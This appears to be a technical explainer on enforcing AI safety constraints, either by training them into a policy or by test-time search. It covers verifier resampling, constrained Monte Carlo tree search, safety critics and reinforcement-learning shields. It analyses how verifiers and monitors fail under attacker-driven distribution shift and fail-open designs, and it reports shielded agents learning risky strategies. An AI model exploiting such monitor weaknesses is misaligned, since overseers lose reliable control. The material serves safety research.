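# Enforcing AI safety constraints by search at test time or by training them into the policy

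## Two places to put a safety constraint

A safety constraint on an AI system is a requirement that limits what the system may do. For example, a chatbot should not explain how to make a nerve agent, and a warehouse robot should keep off the walkways that people use. Developers can impose such a requirement at two points. They can train it into the system, so that its first response already meets the requirement. Or they can leave the trained system unchanged and add a search each time it is used. The system generates several possible responses, a second program scores them, and the search discards the unsafe ones. Many systems combine the two methods. Training has a large one-time cost, while search adds a smaller cost to every use, and the two methods fail under different conditions.

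### Policies, weights and search

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is the rule by which the system acts. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, which means that it gives a probability for each action available in a given situation.

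In current systems, a neural network computes those probabilities using its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Training sets the weights through a procedure called gradient descent. A program runs the network on an example and measures how far the output falls short of a target or how much reward it received. For each weight, the program then calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would have improved the result, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. The program repeats this many times, and the weights stay fixed once the developers stop training.

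A language model fits the same description. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. Each action adds one token to the text, so a single answer may take several hundred actions.

A trained-in constraint is one the policy follows because training changed its weights. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) writes this as replacing the parameters θ with new parameters θ′, which the model then uses to answer every request. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, or make it more likely to give the kind of answer that people or other models prefer when comparing pairs. The same paper notes that each revision is expensive and that new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) can appear faster than developers retrain.

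Test-time search leaves the weights θ unchanged. It needs a scorer, which is any model or program that rates candidates. A scorer that only accepts or rejects them is called a verifier. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search from reinforcement learning by how each uses the reward. In reinforcement learning the reward changes the weights, so its effect lasts and carries over to related tasks, while in search it guides only the work on the current problem.

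AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program for the board game Go, gives an idea of how much search can change behaviour while the weights stay fixed. Its network assigns a probability to every move, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then revises those probabilities by repeatedly simulating possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports the program's Elo rating with and without search. The rating was 3,055 when the program always played the network's most probable move, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The earlier AlphaGo, which also combined a policy network with search, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of the famous Move 37. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000.

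Go is a favourable case because the program can list all the legal moves, so the search can still find an improbable one. With a language model, the candidates are usually samples from the policy. If the policy answers a certain request unsafely nine times in ten, all eight samples in a set of eight will be unsafe about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), leaving the scorer no safe answer to pick.

Some methods fall between the two positions. Search can produce training data. In AlphaGo Zero, gradient descent moved the network's probabilities towards those that the search had found, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for safety, in which a tree search rates lines of reasoning for both helpfulness and harmlessness and supplies the better steps as training examples. A model can also learn in training to reason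 about safety at test time. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the text of safety rules and how to reason about them, so that they work through the relevant rules before answering. No outside program compares candidate answers, but each answer takes extra computation, and the quality of the reasoning depends on the weights.

### What a constraint can require

Researchers usually state safety requirements of this sort as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Each action *a* in state *s* earns a reward *r* and, in the constrained version, also incurs a cost *c* that measures harm. The task is to find the policy π that will

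maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the runs π could produce, the sum goes over the time steps *t* of a run, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and *d* is the limit on harm.

A common way to train towards this goal is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward, which becomes r − λc. The training program raises the penalty λ when the average cost is above the limit *d* and lowers it when the average is below. If training succeeds, the policy's average cost stays within the limit over the situations that came up in training, but individual runs can still exceed it. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven formulations of the constraint, among which three kinds of requirement matter most here: a limit on average cost, a limit on the cost of every run, and a limit at every step, which can serve as a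 ban on particular actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot incurs one unit of cost each time it drives onto a walkway, with a budget of one unit per shift and no discounting. If it has 99 shifts with no incursions and one shift with 100, its average cost is exactly one, so it meets a limit on average cost but fails a limit on every run. A robot with one incursion in every shift meets both limits but still breaks a ban on entering walkways. The three requirements are equivalent only when the budget is zero. Since costs cannot be negative, the average can then be zero only if every run has zero cost.

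Training a policy to meet a safety constraint on average does not guarantee that it will meet the constraint on the next request. *Safety Game* (2025) makes this criticism of language models, whose training produces a static policy with no guarantee for any individual prompt. A check at test time can examine each action or answer before it is released, so it suits bans. How well the ban works then depends on how well the scorer recognises what it should block.

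### Sampling until a verifier accepts

The simplest search is to draw an answer from the policy, check it with a verifier, and draw again if the verifier rejects it. Suppose 10% of the policy's answers are unsafe, and the verifier accepts 5% of unsafe answers and rejects 10% of safe ones. Now suppose attackers find a style of prompt that the safety training did not cover, and 90% of the policy's answers to those prompts are unsafe. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, which can arise from an attack or from a change in circumstances.

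| | Policy unsafe 10% of the time | Policy unsafe 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a draw is safe and accepted | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.810 | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 |
| Chance that a draw is unsafe and accepted | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Chance that the verifier accepts a draw | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Unsafe share of delivered answers | 0.005 / 0.815 ≈ 0.6% | 0.045 / 0.135 ≈ 33% |
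| Average number of draws | 1 / 0.815 ≈ 1.2 | 1 / 0.135 ≈ 7.4 |

The verifier is equally good in both columns. It accepts 90% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones, so it always divides the odds of an unsafe answer by 18. Odds of 1 to 9 fall to 1 to 162, or about 0.6%, but in the shifted case odds of 9 to 1 fall only to 1 to 2, which leaves one accepted answer in three unsafe. To bring the shifted case back to 0.6%, the verifier would have to accept only about one unsafe answer in 1,600 instead of one in 20. The reliability of an outside check, and the compute it needs, therefore depend partly on the policy that generates the answers.

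More retries do not solve the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula, for correct and incorrect answers rather than safe and unsafe ones. Let *p* be the chance that a draw is good, τ the share of good answers that the verifier accepts and *f* the share of bad ones it accepts. The chance that a draw is both good and accepted is then a = τp, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = a + f(1 − p). With at most *N* draws, the chance of delivering a good answer is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). As *N* grows, this approaches a/s, which is two thirds in the shifted case, and never exceeds it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had reached the same conclusion for systems that resample computer programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests accept some faulty programs, no amount of computation removes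 the limit.

The arithmetic rests on three optimistic assumptions: independent draws with the same odds each time, a verifier whose error rates do not change, and unlimited retries.

Repeated samples on one request can reasonably be treated as independent, but unsafe rates differ between requests. If 90% of requests are ordinary and 10% come from attackers, with the unsafe rates in the table, the policy is unsafe on 18% of first draws overall. Putting 18% into the formula predicts that 1.2% of delivered answers will be unsafe. The correct figure is 3.9%, because the system keeps resampling on attackers' requests until an answer passes. Iyengar measured a similar gap in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark on 27% of tries, which would give it a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries if all problems were equally hard. The actual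 figure was 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding verifiers may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to another set of mathematics problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

A verifier's error rates also change when the policy changes. On a benchmark of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are evidently harder to spot. Weak models are still not the safer choice, because they write so many more faulty programs that, as Stroebl and colleagues found, the programs that passed were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. A developer who measures a verifier on one policy and deploys it with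 another cannot assume that the 5% still holds.

Real systems also limit retries. When the limit runs out, a system can either fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which blocks it. The same choice arises when a scorer is unsure. The terms come from security engineering. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes failing open as a design flaw in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than it could have chosen, often to keep the service running.

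With a cap of four draws, the ordinary policy in the example runs out of retries on about one request in 850, so it hardly matters whether the system then fails closed (refuses) or fails open (delivers the last draw). The shifted policy runs out on 56% of requests. If the system fails closed, it refuses those and gives a safe answer to 29% of all requests and an unsafe one to 15%. If it fails open, it gives an unsafe answer to 70% of requests, a modest improvement on the 90% without a verifier.

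Research systems differ in whether they fail closed or open. *Safety Game* fails closed by selecting among candidates under a hard cap on risk and keeping a safe default answer in reserve. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) prunes a tree search with a safety critic, a group of networks trained to estimate the total future harm that follows from an action. It fails open because the search ignores the critic and explores the branch anyway when the networks' estimates disagree too much.

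### Three questions for any safety method

Counting only the draws understates the computation that search needs, because the scorer also has to run. Iyengar counts one call to a language-model judge as equal to generating one answer. On that basis, the shifted policy above needs nearly 15 model calls per delivered answer, compared with one for an unchecked policy. A trained-in constraint may add no computation per answer, but it requires computation for training, and again whenever developers revise the rules.

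In the worked example, distribution shift affected only the policy. In practice, the scorer is often a learned model too, so conditions that are new to the policy may also be new to the scorer. Parthasarathy and colleagues train their safety critic in a simulator, and they acknowledge that a large mismatch between the simulator and the real environment can still affect how the system performs.

Whether search corrects a policy's unsafe tendencies or amplifies them can depend entirely on the scorer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small language models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones, drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, and compared several rules for choosing among them. They measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce unsafe output. The policies and the number of samples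 were the same for every rule. Choosing at random changed the attack success rate by less than 3% relative to a single sample. Choosing the answer whose internal representation least resembled its representation in the same model before this training lowered the rate by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. Choosing the answer in which the model had the most confidence, a rule that earlier work had found useful in mathematics, raised it by between 46% and 87%. In many of the cases where a single sample failed, more than half of the eight answers were safe.

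## Tree search that prunes unsafe branches

Tree search builds a plan one action at a time, so a safety check can reject a plan after its first few steps, before the program spends computation on the rest. A verifier that checks only finished answers can't save that computation. Researchers have studied this kind of pruning mostly in grid worlds and driving simulators, where they can count every action and its penalty.

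### How the tree grows

MCTS needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state. The planner uses it to build a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) describes four phases, which the planner repeats many times before each real action:

1. Selection: starting from the current state, the planner follows branches down to a leaf, a node at the edge of the tree.
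2. Expansion: it adds a new node below that leaf.
3. Simulation: it plays on from there with a simple default policy to estimate how much reward can be expected.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back up the path and updates the averages and visit counts along the way.

The usual rule for selection, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the average reward found so far, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s, a) counts the times the planner tried the action there, and C sets how much to explore. Suppose a state has 100 visits. The planner has tried one action 80 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.5. With C = √2 the scores are 0.94 and 1.18, so the planner tries the second action next, although its average is lower. Promising actions get most of the visits, and neglected ones still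 get an occasional look.

This formula has no cost term, so plain MCTS will cross a hazard if the reward lies on the other side. In *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025) ran plain MCTS on a grid with scattered hazard cells. It tended to head diagonally for the goal and often stepped on the hazards.

### Adjusting a penalty during planning

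A planner can keep a second average for cost and block any branch where that average exceeds the limit, but this worked badly as a baseline in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018). Early simulations, run before the planner has found good actions, incur high costs on nearly every branch, so the baseline blocked all the actions and, as its rules required in that case, chose one at random. On a small problem with an average cost limit of 1, it incurred a cost of 12.74.

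Their own method blocks nothing. It subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, as in the training methods described earlier, but it sets the weight λ (the Lagrange multiplier) during planning. After every simulation the planner applies the update

λ ← λ + α (Q_C − ĉ)

where Q_C is the current cost estimate for the best action at the root, ĉ is the budget and α is a step size. As λ rises, costly branches lose visits. On the problem where the baseline incurred 12.74, this method incurred 0.79.

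Lee and colleagues also tested the planner on the video game Pong, with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. With a cost limit of 50, the planner won by about 21 points to 3 at an average cost of 49.95. With a limit of 20, it lost by about 20 to 2 and still exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 25.4.

The algorithm's original name is CC-POMCP, because it also handles problems where the planner cannot see the whole state. Parthasarathy and colleagues, whose C-MCTS is the main subject of this section, call it CC-MCP and find three faults in it. First, it needs many simulations to tune λ, since it has to explore both safe and unsafe paths. Second, it acts too conservatively and gives up reward that the budget would allow. Third, it takes its cost estimates from the planning simulator, which has to be fast and is therefore often inaccurate.

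### Learning the constraint before deployment

C-MCTS trains a safety critic before deployment to estimate future cost. It assumes that developers have two simulators: a slow, accurate one for training the critic, and a fast, rough one for planning during deployment.

To collect training data, the developers pick a value of λ, run MCTS on the reward minus λ times the cost, and record what happens in the accurate simulator. They then adjust λ and repeat the search until the average cost is just within the budget, keeping the data from every value of λ. The runs range from reckless at low λ to cautious at high λ, so the recordings cover many states where a single choice decides whether the run will exceed the budget. Data from only the final policy, which stays within the budget on average, would contain few such states.

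The critic is an ensemble of neural networks. Each learns to predict the cost of the current step plus its own prediction for the next step, a technique called temporal-difference learning. This target varies less than the total cost of a simulated run, which depends on chance events at every step. The developers then test the planner with the new critic in the accurate simulator. If the planner exceeds the cost budget, they gather more data and train the critic again.

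The test also corrects the critic when it underestimates the cost of an action, but not when it overestimates it. If the estimate is too low, the planner tries the action in the accurate simulator, the high cost shows up in the data, and the next version of the critic predicts it. The planner prunes actions whose cost the critic overestimates, so it never gathers the data that would correct those estimates. Parthasarathy and colleagues use this asymmetry to argue that repeated training eventually produces a planner that keeps to the budget, possibly with some loss of reward. Their argument covers the simulator used for training, and nothing corrects the critic after deployment.

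During use, the critic intervenes only in the expansion phase. For each action available at a leaf, the networks produce a mean prediction and a standard deviation, which measures how far they disagree. If the standard deviation is no higher than a threshold σ_max, the planner prunes the action when

cost so far on this path + γᵗ × predicted future cost > ĉ

where *t* is the number of steps from the root to the leaf. If the standard deviation is above the threshold, the planner disregards the prediction and keeps the action.

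For example, suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of two walkway incursions per shift, with no discounting. The search has reached a leaf along a path that already includes one incursion, and four actions are available there.

| Action | Predicted future cost | Standard deviation | Total cost | Result if σ_max = 0.5 | Result if σ_max = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the aisle | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.4 | kept | kept |
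| Cut the corner | 1.3 | 0.08 | 2.3 | pruned | pruned |
| Cross the loading bay | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | pruned | kept |
| Take the new ramp | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | kept | kept |

The last three actions have the same predicted total, which is over budget. The planner still allows the ramp at either threshold because the networks' predictions for it differ too much, perhaps because the ramp rarely appeared in training. Lowering the threshold lets more risky actions through, because the predictions must then agree more closely before the planner uses them to rule out an action.

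C-MCTS therefore still learns the constraint as network weights, as a safety-trained policy does, but the weights belong to a separate network that can only remove options. Developers could lower the budget ĉ without retraining, although the training data would still be concentrated around the old limit.

### Results in Rocksample and Safe Gridworld

In Rocksample, a rover crosses a grid of good and bad rocks, knowing where the rocks are but not which are good. It earns 10 points for each good rock and for leaving on the right-hand side, loses 10 for each bad rock, and loses 100 for leaving on any other side. A sensor can test rocks from a distance, with readings that are reliable close up and nearly random far away. Each reading adds a cost of 1, and the total discounted cost of an episode must not exceed 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reading on the fifteenth move counts as about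 0.5. The cost is a stand-in for harm, since using the sensor too often does no damage.

Parthasarathy and colleagues ran 100 episodes on each of several grids. C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-MCP, kept its average cost just under the limit, and broke the limit in fewer episodes than either CC-MCP or plain MCTS. Plain MCTS, given the best fixed λ in advance, also earned more reward than CC-MCP and had an average cost close to the limit, but it had many violations. C-MCTS tests each simulated path separately, so a low-cost path cannot offset a high-cost one.

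The number of simulations per decision differed greatly:

| Grid size and number of rocks | CC-MCP: simulations | CC-MCP: reward | C-MCTS: simulations | C-MCTS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 1,048,576 | 13.72 | 1,024 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 1,048,576 | 9.83 | 1,024 | 11.00 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 1,048,576 | 5.26 | 1,024 | 7.14 |
| 15 × 15, 11 or more rocks | not achieved | not achieved | 256 | 14.29 |

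CC-MCP did not reach a comparable reward on the largest grid, which had 15 rocks. Elsewhere, C-MCTS matched or beat CC-MCP with about a thousandth of the simulations. That ratio overstates the saving in computation because it leaves out the offline training and the work of running the ensemble at each expansion. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because they wrote their method in Python, while the CC-MCP program was in C++, which is faster.

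They then varied the threshold on the 7 × 7 grid. At σ_max = 0.5 the rover stayed within the limit. At 0.1 its average cost exceeded the limit and violations were far more common, because the planner disregarded most of the critic's predictions and explored branches that the critic would have pruned, like the loading bay in the example above. A version that failed closed would prune those branches instead, and a tight threshold would make the rover overcautious.

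The critic also depends on the simulator that produced its training data. In another test, the training simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 11.7% in one version and up to 32.5% in the other. The rover was safer with the smaller error and violated the limit with the larger one. The researchers think this happened because the critic had learned to rely too heavily on the sensor's readings.

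Safe Gridworld tests the opposite case, where the planning simulator is wrong and the training simulator is nearly right. An agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid from the bottom left to the top right and must never enter an unsafe square, so its budget is zero. In the top row, wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3. The planning simulator has no wind, and the training simulator has wind with probability 0.25. Over 100 episodes, CC-MCP sometimes took the route along the top and was blown into unsafe squares, even though it ran about a million simulations per decision. C-MCTS ran only 512 per decision, but it stayed in the two right-hand columns and had no violations.

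This result shows the value of training the critic with some wind rather than none. It is weaker evidence about how accurate the critic must be, because any real chance of entering an unsafe square exceeds a budget of zero, whether the wind blows 25% or 30% of the time. CC-MCP also had no access to the better simulator, so the comparison partly measures the effect of that extra information.

### Planning with trade-off curves

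In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) estimate costs during the search and train nothing beforehand. They trace the weakness of CC-MCP to its use of a single number, λ, to weigh cost against reward. Until λ settles near the right value, the planner gathers data with policies that are too risky or too cautious.

At each node, Threshold UCT stores a Pareto curve of the best reward achievable at each level of cost. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.5, and the nearest points on the curve are an action with cost 0.2 and reward 4 and another with cost 0.8 and reward 10. The planner chooses between them with equal probability, so the average cost is exactly 0.5 and the average reward is 7. Plans that maximise reward under such a limit often have to randomise in this way.

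After each action, the planner must also update the remaining cost budget, and Kurečka and colleagues found an error in how CC-MCP does this. In their example the budget is 0.5, and an action leads with equal chance to a good state or a bad one. The agent always incurs a cost of 1 in the bad state, which contributes 0.5 to the expected cost and uses up the budget, so it must incur no cost in the good state. CC-MCP carries the full 0.5 forward into both states, so the agent incurs 0.5 in the good state and its expected cost rises to 0.75. Threshold UCT instead divides the budget between the outcomes, assigning 0 to the good state and 1 to the bad one. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, if some plan can meet the limit, enough simulations will bring Threshold UCT's expected cost below the limit or as close to it as desired.

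They compared the two methods, along with an older one called RAMCP, on gridworlds and on a simulation of driving to maintenance jobs in Manhattan, with 300 runs per configuration. RAMCP searches for reward alone and considers cost only when it chooses the action to take. At the longest time limit in Manhattan, its average cost was within the budget in 25% of configurations, compared with 75% for Threshold UCT and 94% for CC-MCP. CC-MCP stayed within the budget by refusing almost every job, and its reward was as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's. RAMCP's poor result suggests that applying a constraint only at the end is too late, because the search has already used its simulations on plans that the constraint rules out.

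The curves take longer to update than single averages. In the small gridworlds, Threshold UCT completed about a third as many simulations as CC-MCP in the same time. Kurečka and colleagues did not test C-MCTS, so their paper does not directly compare the two remedies for CC-MCP's faults. Threshold UCT still takes its costs from the planning simulator, so it would have no reason to avoid the top row of Safe Gridworld if the simulator had no wind.

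### Rare disasters and inaccurate simulators

In more recent work, Zhang, Ghosh and Lan have the planner limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 10%. Measured over the worst 10% of shifts, the earlier warehouse robot with all its incursions in one shift out of a hundred scores 10, and the robot with one incursion in every shift scores 1.

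Limiting rare events takes many simulations because few of them contain such an event. The guarantee for their first method, CVaR-MCTS, requires a minimum number of visits to each internal node of the tree. Their formula gives a minimum of about 148,000 visits per node for one cost scaled between 0 and 1, when the guarantee covers the worst 10% of runs with a margin of error of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

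*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) minimises a measure that gives extra weight to high costs, (1/β) ln E[exp(βz)], where *z* is the total cost of a run. With β = 0.1, the robot with one disastrous shift scores about 54, and the robot with one incursion per shift scores 1. A larger β makes the planner more averse to disasters but makes its estimates converge more slowly. The method sets no limit on cost, so a developer has to find a value of β that produces acceptable behaviour.

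Zhang, Ghosh and Lan also compared search with policies that had a constraint trained in. In a simulated highway task, their second method, W-MCTS, had an average cost of 0.148, compared with 0.651 for TRPO-Lagrange, which trains a policy with an adjustable penalty on cost, and 0.573 for plain MCTS with no constraint. Because the trained policy did worse than unconstrained search, we can't attribute the gap to whether the constraint was applied during search or training. The task also involved little conflict between safety and reward. For all seven methods, average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00, and the method with the lowest cost also had the highest reward.

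W-MCTS treats uncertain actions as more dangerous, whereas C-MCTS exempts them from pruning. W-MCTS adds a margin to an action's estimated cost. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is larger in states that the search has rarely visited. This suits errors caused by too few samples, but if the search runs in a fixed simulator, more visits will not make the simulator more realistic.

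Chess and Go avoid this problem because their rules are a perfect simulator. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, point out that much of the success of MCTS depends on the simulator matching the real environment. Their version allows for errors in both the simulated events and the rewards. Its estimates converge at a rate comparable to that of standard MCTS, with the error halving when the number of simulations quadruples.

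*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) directly tests such a mismatch on Frozen Lake, a 16 × 16 grid where the agent sometimes slips. The experimenters fixed the true chance of slipping and varied the chance that the planner assumed. As the gap between them grew, the success rate of the new planner, CAR-MCTS, stayed comparatively stable, while an earlier planner designed for robustness had no consistent advantage over an ordinary one. Robust planners of this kind plan for a range of possible environments, and the experimenters used the smallest range that included the true chance of slipping. Outside an experiment, developers would have to estimate that range.

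## Shields placed over reinforcement-learning agents

A shield lets a reinforcement-learning agent choose its own actions, unlike the planners described so far, and blocks or replaces only those that a separate safety analysis rules out. Developers compute a standard shield from an explicit model of the environment, whereas the critic in C-MCTS learns from recorded runs. With a standard shield, developers can prove that the agent stays safe, provided the model is right.

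### Calculating which actions to allow

Computing a shield requires a model that lists the states, the actions and their possible outcomes, and a rule that marks some states as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that must not hit a building while a south-west wind may push it diagonally off course. The program starts with the set of unsafe cells on a map, adds every cell where the wind could carry the drone into the set whatever the drone does, and repeats this until there are no more to add. A cell just west of a building joins the set because the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The shield then allows only actions that keep the drone out of the set in any wind.

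This standard is often too strict, since even a tiny chance of an accident is enough to block an action. Many shields therefore work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

Here the sum goes over the possible next states s′, P is the model's probability of reaching s′, and p(s′) is the chance of a later violation if the agent acts as safely as it can from there on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the shielded policy as

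π_shield(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

where S is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one. Z is the total probability that the original policy π gave to the allowed actions, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the warehouse robot's policy gives a 60% chance to crossing a walkway, 30% to waiting and 10% to a detour, and their respective risks are 8%, 1% and 2%. With a risk limit of δ = 5%, the shield blocks the crossing, and the robot waits with probability 75% and takes the detour with probability 25%. With δ = 0.5%, every action exceeds the limit. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows the least risky action, so the robot waits, although the risk is twice the limit.

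A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe a four-step task in which the agent chooses at each step between a safe action A and an action B that causes an accident with probability 0.1. The rule limits the chance of an accident over all four steps to 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once. But the risk of B is calculated as if the agent will choose A from then on, so it is exactly 0.1 at every step. A shield with δ = 0.1 would therefore allow B at all four steps, and taking it each time raises the chance of an accident to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

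A shield that keeps count of the risk already taken does not fully solve the problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal chance, each room offers one action that always causes an accident, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both causes an accident every time. Once the robot is in a room, its path does not show what the policy would have done in the other. The shield must therefore either block some safe policies or let an unsafe one through. Threshold UCT avoids this problem because it plans for both rooms and can divide the allowed risk between them.

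Heck and colleagues also build shields that do guarantee the limit, by permitting some risky choices and blocking the rest. These shields become more permissive as they process more recorded histories, but can need a very large number of them.

### What an agent learns behind a shield

Developers can keep a shield on during both training and use, add it only at deployment, or train with it and then remove it. The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" each have two meanings in the literature. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes a preemptive shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions, from a post-posed shield, which overwrites an unsafe choice, and many later papers call these pre-shields and post-shields. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) instead use the terms for a shield applied during training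 and a shield added afterwards.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) studied how a shield affects learning in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash. The shield's rule forbids collisions. The game has too many positions to analyse in advance, so the shield searches during play. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

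The researchers trained a neural network in four ways, with rewards that encouraged it to cut off the opponent, which requires getting dangerously close. In two of the four, the agent also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked, so that it would learn which actions were unsafe. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to a risk limit of 1%.

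| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield (1% limit) | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties (1% limit) | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties (50% limit) | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well. The widest gap, 19 games in 1,000, could easily be chance, and no agent lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent trained without one won 94 more games than the next best. Luck in the games can't explain a gap that large, though luck in training could explain part of it. On a second map, where the rewards favoured eating apples, training without a shield again gave the best results when the shield was off.

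An unshielded agent learns to avoid collisions because they reduce its reward. An agent behind a shield never collides, so nothing lowers the value it assigns to the blocked actions, and it may rate them as highly as safe ones once the shield is removed. The penalties only partly corrected this. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues suggest that the danger may be harder to learn because the penalty applies to a move that might lead to a crash some steps later, rather than to the move that causes the crash.

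The shield also led all three agents that trained behind it to concentrate on making the opponent crash into them, rather than on eating apples at a safe distance. It had removed most of the danger of getting close, so it probably strengthened a risky tendency in the policy while preventing the resulting harm.

### Removing the shield or keeping it on

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, had more success with removing a shield. They used six grid-world tasks in which the agent cannot observe the whole state, and trained each agent for 5,000 episodes. In two of the settings, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, and the agent went on learning. They counted the episodes with a safety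 violation, averaged over the six tasks:

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield is removed gradually, the agent occasionally takes an unsafe action and receives the penalty, while the shield still blocks most other unsafe actions. The agent learns to imitate the shield, but not perfectly. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when it is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

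Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues tested whether a shield that is on during use should also be on during training. In one of their tasks, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. An agent trained without the shield had an average cost of 11,371, which mainly reflects the distance between the cars, and the shield intervened 13.5 times on average. An agent trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, 39% less. Choosing the shield's replacement actions to minimise cost reduced it by only 5%. The researchers' explanation is that the first agent had learned a strategy that relied on unsafe actions, which the shield kept interrupting, while the second had learned the best strategy available within the shield's limits.

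The three studies disagree less than they appear to. In Snake, the researchers tested fixed policies right after removing the shield, whereas Carr and colleagues' agents had up to 4,000 more episodes to learn what the shield had been preventing. The unshielded agents in the grid worlds were also weaker than the unshielded snake, which learned well. Rewards in the grid worlds are rare, and the shield helped agents find any at all. In one maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it.

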